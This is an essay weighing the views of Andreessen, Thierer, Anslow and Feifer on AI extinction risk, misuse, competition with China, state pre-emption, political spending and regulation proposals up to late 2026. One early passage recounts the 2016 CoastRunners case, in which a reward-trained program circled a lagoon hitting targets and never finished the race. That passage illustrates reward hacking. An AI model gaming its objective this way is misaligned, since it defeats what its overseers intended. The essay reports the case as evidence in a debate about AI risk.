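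Andreessen himself expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", a role nobody has expected of an ordinary appliance. He makes a stronger point when he asks the people who warn of extinction for a testable hypothesis, including what would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Researchers can't test extinction itself, but they can test parts of the argument, such as whether a machine will pursue an objective in ways that the people who set it did not intend.

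In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so the researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored higher than human players.

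The program was not alive, yet it pursued an objective in a way its makers did not want. That is goal-directed behaviour in the sense that matters for safety, and it makes "controlled by people" sound too confident. But people had chosen the objective and could change it once they saw the result, and steering a boat in circles is very different from planning to seize power. The case is therefore strong evidence against Andreessen's reason for ruling out extinction from AI, though only weak evidence that AI will cause it.

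His description of people who worry about AI as a "cult" has a similar problem. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* points out that hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent people signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They could be mistaken, but they include some of the people who know the technology best.

Thierer takes the subject more seriously. In his 2023 study, he says that "existential" should refer to the continued existence of humanity, and that critics who apply it to social media are inflating a threat. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the most important work on the risk from AI. He also accepts that lethal autonomous weapons, such as armed drones that choose their own targets, could do catastrophic and irreversible harm, and that "some degree" of precautionary regulation may be necessary for them. This is a notable exception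 for the leading advocate of permissionless innovation. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a much vaguer target.

Elsewhere Thierer says, more harshly, that some policymakers are about to swap a "hypothetic" existential risk from powerful AI for a "very real" one, authoritarian government control over computing and science. However bad such control would be, it counts as an existential risk under his own strict definition only if it ends in extinction. His claim looks like the threat inflation he warns about.

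Anslow is as dismissive of some of today's experts as he is of Wiener, and says they make "wild prognostications". But he thinks one fear of AI deserves serious consideration. McBride uses this fear to advertise his interview with Anslow, but doesn't name it in the announcement. It may be a fear about who controls AI, but that is a guess based on Anslow telling the Rational Optimist Society that the panic is really about power.

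Feifer, the editor of Entrepreneur, seems never to have set out a view on extinction. The interviewer Cal Fussman raised "the end of humanity" with him in 2023, but the episode's description says only that Feifer calmed fears of AI by recalling earlier panics. In the TriNet talk that year, he said it was too early to know whether AI was the most transformative technology yet. He thought it "entirely possible" that most predictions about it would prove wrong within 10 to 20 years. Someone who doubts the predictions has little reason to dwell on extinction, but that doubt doesn't address the arguments of people who worry about it.

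### Misuse and rivalry

Andreessen fully agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He is calm about this because hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes and defenders will have AI too. For example, engineers can counter fake videos by building systems that use cryptographic signatures to prove a recording is genuine.

That is a sensible answer to fraud, but his own list of crimes also includes making a bioweapon. Prosecuting someone after a pandemic has started would help very little, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it would give people more power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Andreessen's essay closely fits that description. He dismisses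 the risk of extinction and accepts misuse as a separate risk, although misuse could cause extinction.

Thierer concedes a wider range of dangers. He writes that the technology behind universal translation could also produce deepfakes that would be "greatly destabilizing" to trust and public order. He thinks automated policing with facial recognition may call for precaution too. In their primer, he, Weiss-Blatt and their colleagues grant that AI raises "many serious issues". He hesitates over misinformation because officials would have to define it first. He recalls the row in 2022 over a Disinformation Governance Board that the Biden administration wanted to create.

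Anslow sees faked images as a real but old problem, which is why he wrote a Freethink column on the fake photographs of 1912. The comparison is useful for working out what a law should cover, but less so for judging scale, because a forger in 1912 needed skill and a darkroom for each picture.

Feifer worries more about AI's mistakes than about its malicious use. When the TriNet host asked about competitors who might use AI to damage a company's brand, he talked about disruption and opportunity. But he brought up hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, and called them "real" and "problematic". He thought AI could make legal help affordable for ordinary people, but he urged lawyers to be very conservative with it because people's lives and businesses are at stake. He said that financial rules exist for good reason and that letting ChatGPT make his financial decisions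 "sounds crazy". This advice is modest and practical, and people can check it against experience more easily than anything the other three say about danger.

Andreessen's greatest fear is that China will dominate AI instead of the United States and its allies. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI purely as a tool for controlling its population and plans to spread that approach abroad through 5G networks, development loans and apps such as TikTok. China's government does use AI for surveillance and censorship, so the worry has a basis. But "purely" is an overstatement, because Chinese companies also sell AI for the same everyday uses as American ones.

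His argument is also hard to reconcile with what he says elsewhere in the essay. He says AI is "like air" and anyone can learn to build it from free courses when he discusses a ban, but he treats it as something one side can win when he discusses China. Both could be true if only the most advanced systems matter, but he doesn't say so. He also never says what would count as Chinese dominance or how anyone would know it was near, though he puts the same questions to people who fear extinction. His firm invests in AI companies, which stand to gain if Washington decides to race China.

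Thierer shares the concern, but less strongly. In his 2023 study he wanted the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities while still talking to other countries about dangerous uses. He returned to the subject in February 2025 in a series on "China's DeepSeek Moment", after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. Feifer mentions foreign competition only as a reason not to halt AI development at home. Anslow seems to have written little about China. His closest article, on the years when American officials classed a Mac as a munition, suggests that he finds strategic fears about computers overdone.

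## What do they want governments, companies and workers to do?

Feifer advises businesses and their workers. Thierer writes detailed plans for Congress, and Andreessen has a five-point plan and the money to campaign for it. Anslow doesn't seem to have published a programme, but he has drawn a lesson for lawmakers from a bill that failed in 1912.

### Feifer's advice to firms

Feifer thinks people waste effort debating whether AI should happen when it already has. In his 2023 talk for TriNet, he told companies to look for practices that were failing before AI and let the technology end them. His favourite example is the billable hour at a law firm he visited, whose chief executive had already hired an AI expert. Feifer says everybody hates the system, but lawyers had no reason to give it up. Once a machine can draft a motion in minutes, a firm that sells hours has to find something else to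 sell.

That pressure is real, but clients may not benefit. A firm could charge a fixed price for each motion and keep the savings, unless a rival undercut it.

Feifer makes the same argument about student essays, which he calls "a terrible way" to find out what somebody has learned. But writing an essay is also practice in thinking a question through, so a student who leaves it to ChatGPT loses that practice even if the teacher finds a better test.

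Feifer also wants firms to ask what purpose they serve instead of defending what they have always done. At Entrepreneur, he said, articles by small business owners often attract as many readers as articles by professionals. That is a problem for the magazine only if its purpose is to publish professional writers rather than to serve readers. He also cited AppFolio, which had booked him to speak a few weeks later. Its software uses AI to tell tenants in their own languages that the lift is broken. Property managers could spend the time they save on helping residents, Feifer said, and might even charge them more rent. He didn't discuss whether tenants would want more help at a higher rent.

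He thinks firms with time to spare should experiment with AI or assign someone to do it. He doesn't tell everyone to hurry, and in September 2023 he thought firms without the time had not yet fallen behind.

He says much less about politics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Jason Feifer on Managing Change in Life and Society*, a friendly notice from a free-market think tank, says his book mentions a few foolish old laws but "generally stops short" of applying his ideas to policy. In the TriNet talk, he opposed asking Congress to halt AI because that would stop development only in America and leave it to other countries. This is a good objection to a halt by one country, but a weaker one if several countries agree to stop. He welcomed a debate about AI and intellectual property, but when the host asked who owns what an AI system produces, he said he wasn't a lawyer and couldn't answer.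 He also said people should "figure out solutions" to the disruption, but named none for workers who lose their jobs.

### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Thierer has long defended permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without getting permission first, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. He published a book with that title in 2014. The opposite is the precautionary principle, which restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe.

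Under permissionless innovation, the burden of proof falls on the regulator instead, who must show that the technology does harm.

Allowing a new technology by default risks harm, while holding it back until it is proven safe risks losing its benefits. Suppose a technology has a probability *p* of being harmful, in which case it would do damage *D* before anyone could stop it. If it is safe, the public loses benefits *B* by waiting to find out. Waiting is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If *p* is 5 percent, *D* has to be more than 19 times *B*. That is rarely true of a faulty app, which its makers can fix quickly, but it could easily be true of a technology that could start a pandemic. Permissionless innovation therefore works best where people can notice a harm early and undo it. Thierer accepts this to some extent, since he makes an exception for autonomous weapons.

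### Thierer's plans for Congress

Thierer turned the principle into specific measures in his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024). He asked for a "learning period moratorium", during which Congress would:

- create no new agency to regulate AI in general
- allow no new licensing schemes for AI
- block open-ended liability for algorithms
- override state and local rules that interfere with a national market in AI

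Existing laws on matters such as civil rights and consumer protection would still apply, and states would keep some powers over education, insurance and policing. He also wanted every federal department to review its own rules. Congress could then relax the rules that already hold AI back and fill any gaps with targeted remedies.

Thierer presents the moratorium as a chance to test predictions before making rules. That is sensible, but he doesn't say how long the moratorium should last or what evidence would end it. The 2023 pause letter, which he opposed, did set a minimum of six months. One of his precedents is a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of private human spaceflight for a learning period, originally meant to last eight years. Congress has extended it repeatedly, and it now runs until 2028.

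In 2025 the House of Representatives passed part of Thierer's plan, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That September, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he suggested that Congress either try again or pass a law overriding particular kinds of state law. He contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" model with America's "try-first" philosophy, and warned that states were importing the European model through more than 1,000 pending bills.

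Thierer would stop states from regulating the most advanced AI models and the laboratories that build them. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would oversee the models' safety through its new AI centre, and Congress could give it more power and money. States could no longer make developers audit their systems for bias in advance, but could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. He was also open to "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability. In 2024 he had stressed much more what the government should not create.

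Thierer's best argument for pre-emption is that a big state can in effect regulate the whole country, because companies will build one product to the strictest standard. But if Congress overrides the state laws before it has agreed on federal ones, advanced models could go without specific rules for years. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued against pre-emption at the hearing where Thierer testified. Thierer's testimony cites two articles from Andreessen's firm, though Andreessen wrote neither, so Thierer is less independent of the others on policy than on history.

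### The bills and the accord of 2026

Congress still hasn't decided whether to pre-empt state AI laws. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, drafted by a Republican and a Democrat, as the latest attempt. In November the Democrat, Lori Trahan, released an updated version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that this bill would set a federal floor for AI law. A floor normally lets states pass stricter laws, so the bill wouldn't give Thierer the single national standard he wants.

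In June 2026 the press reported that the White House might offer technology companies pre-emption in return for their support for online safety bills. Thierer and Josh Withrow told the companies to refuse in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). Thierer has also defended Anthropic, which favours more regulation than he does, against the Trump administration. In an article that the institute excerpted as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he complained that the administration's priority was apparently now "first and foremost taking down Anthropic".

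Thierer's harshest words are for Senator Bernie Sanders, who in September 2026 introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. The bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department to control the technology and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman rank these measures among the most radical ever proposed in American legislation.

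Thierer and Thielman also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself. In June they attacked his plan for a public fund to share the profits of AI, in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), and they now point out that a pause would leave less profit to share. That is true, but someone can consistently want to stop the most dangerous systems and share the profits from the rest. Thierer and Thielman suspect that the real aim is government control, but this is a guess about motive. The bill also directs the government to seek agreements with other countries, which partly meets Feifer's objection to a purely American halt.

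The day after their article appeared, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Thierer doesn't seem to have published a response, but voluntary commitments suit his general approach much better than Sanders's bill does.

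### Andreessen's five proposals

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) ends with a plan:

1. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not shield them from competition.
2. Start-ups should have the same freedom, with no government help.
3. Open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, should face no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments and private companies should use AI for defence against crime and attack, and to fight hunger, disease and climate change.
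5. Western companies, scientists and governments should work together to make their AI dominant worldwide, including inside China.

These aims conflict in places. Andreessen wants start-ups to get no government assistance, yet he also wants the government's "full power" behind American AI. He doesn't explain how the West would stay ahead of China if Chinese companies could freely download Western open-source models. He relies mostly on existing criminal law to deal with misuse, and adds that if someone finds a new bad use, "we ban that use". But nobody can recall an open-source model once people have copied it, so the police would have to catch each offender separately.

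### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's main argument against new AI rules comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who described "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Andreessen illustrates it with the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the ban closed down their lawful competitors.

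In the AI version, the Baptists are people who truly fear a disaster. The bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies, who would profit if licences and paperwork kept start-ups and open-source developers out of the market. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

His example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", meaning their collapse would wreck the economy. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but Andreessen says the big banks took control of the reform and are now much larger.

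The Senate's vote against breaking up the largest banks is good evidence that a powerful industry can weaken a reform. The banks' growth is poor evidence that regulation made the industry powerful, because some of it came from mergers during the crisis, before Dodd-Frank passed, as when JPMorgan Chase took over Washington Mutual. The law also put the largest banks through regular stress tests that small banks don't face.

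The AI companies have only sometimes acted as the theory predicts. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, much as a bootlegger would. Since then OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen have helped pay for a campaign against regulation.

The same test applies to Andreessen. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen condemns his critics' motives but never examines his own, although he gets richer as AI succeeds. Andreessen isn't strictly a bootlegger, since he profits from the absence of restrictions rather than from the restrictions themselves. But the same kind of alliance can form against regulation, when sincere believers in free markets lend credibility to investors who want fewer rules.

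Andreessen rightly concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough. He could be right about Dodd-Frank despite his investments, as a safety researcher could be about AI despite her salary. Interests matter most when a person makes a claim without evidence, for instance about how badly a rule would hurt start-ups. The theory is also a reason to watch the White House accord, because if its standards became compulsory, six large companies would already comply and their smaller rivals might not.

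### Andreessen's political money

Andreessen now pays to promote his views. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and that Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Gage, it argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China. It also wants one federal law to override state laws, which is close to what Thierer asked for in 2025.

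The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies and their leaders before the midterm elections at more than $180 million. That figure includes money from Anthropic, so not all of it went towards Andreessen's aims.

Andreessen's side got little for its money. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the super PAC had started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. By Gage's count, groups on Andreessen's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that want tighter control of AI spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Candidates lose for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think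 about AI law. Still, in an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

### Anslow and the fake photographs of 1912

Anslow's advice to lawmakers comes from a story in Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912*. In 1911, tourists in Washington could buy fake photographs of themselves with President William Taft. The next year, the authorities found one on a fugitive wanted for people trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it that July. The bill would have banned making, selling, publishing or showing a fake photograph of anyone without permission, with a penalty of up to six months in jail. A photography magazine warned that the law would expose photographers and publishers to constant blackmail. The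 bill died in the Senate, apparently without a vote.

Anslow thinks the bill was too broad because it focused on speculative harms instead of specific, proven ones. Today it would criminalize editing a holiday picture without asking everyone in it. He suggests, fairly tentatively, that people drafting AI rules could learn from this.

The lesson is sound, but Anslow's evidence also shows what can happen when lawmakers do nothing. He found reports from 1891 and 1905 of criminals selling fake nude pictures of women or using them for blackmail. That harm was proven before Lodge introduced his bill, and a narrower law could have dealt with it. Blackmail was already a crime, as Andreessen would point out, but a fake picture can ruin someone even if nobody demands money. In 2025, Congress passed a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. It is the kind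 of specific rule Anslow recommends, but it came more than a century after the cases he describes.

### Reforming institutions without expecting superintelligence

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both the panic and the four writers' remedies in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast the technology improves. They therefore want to reform institutions, and they consider resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against the dangers.

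Thierer and two co-authors also argued, in a 2023 essay that he quoted on the Technology Liberation Front, that many uses of AI would take years to spread. They argued that existing laws could probably manage those uses. Kapoor and his colleagues see slow adoption as a reason to reform institutions, while Thierer sees it as a reason to rely on existing ones and add new tools when problems arise.

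Using AI in cyberdefence and biological defence, as Andreessen urges, would also make society more resilient. But he relies mainly on better technology and doesn't mention reforming the courts, schools or agencies that would have to cope if it failed. Feifer comes closer to proposing institutional reform when he tells schools to replace the essay and law firms to replace the billable hour. He leaves each to find its own replacement, which is probably easier for a law firm than for a school system.
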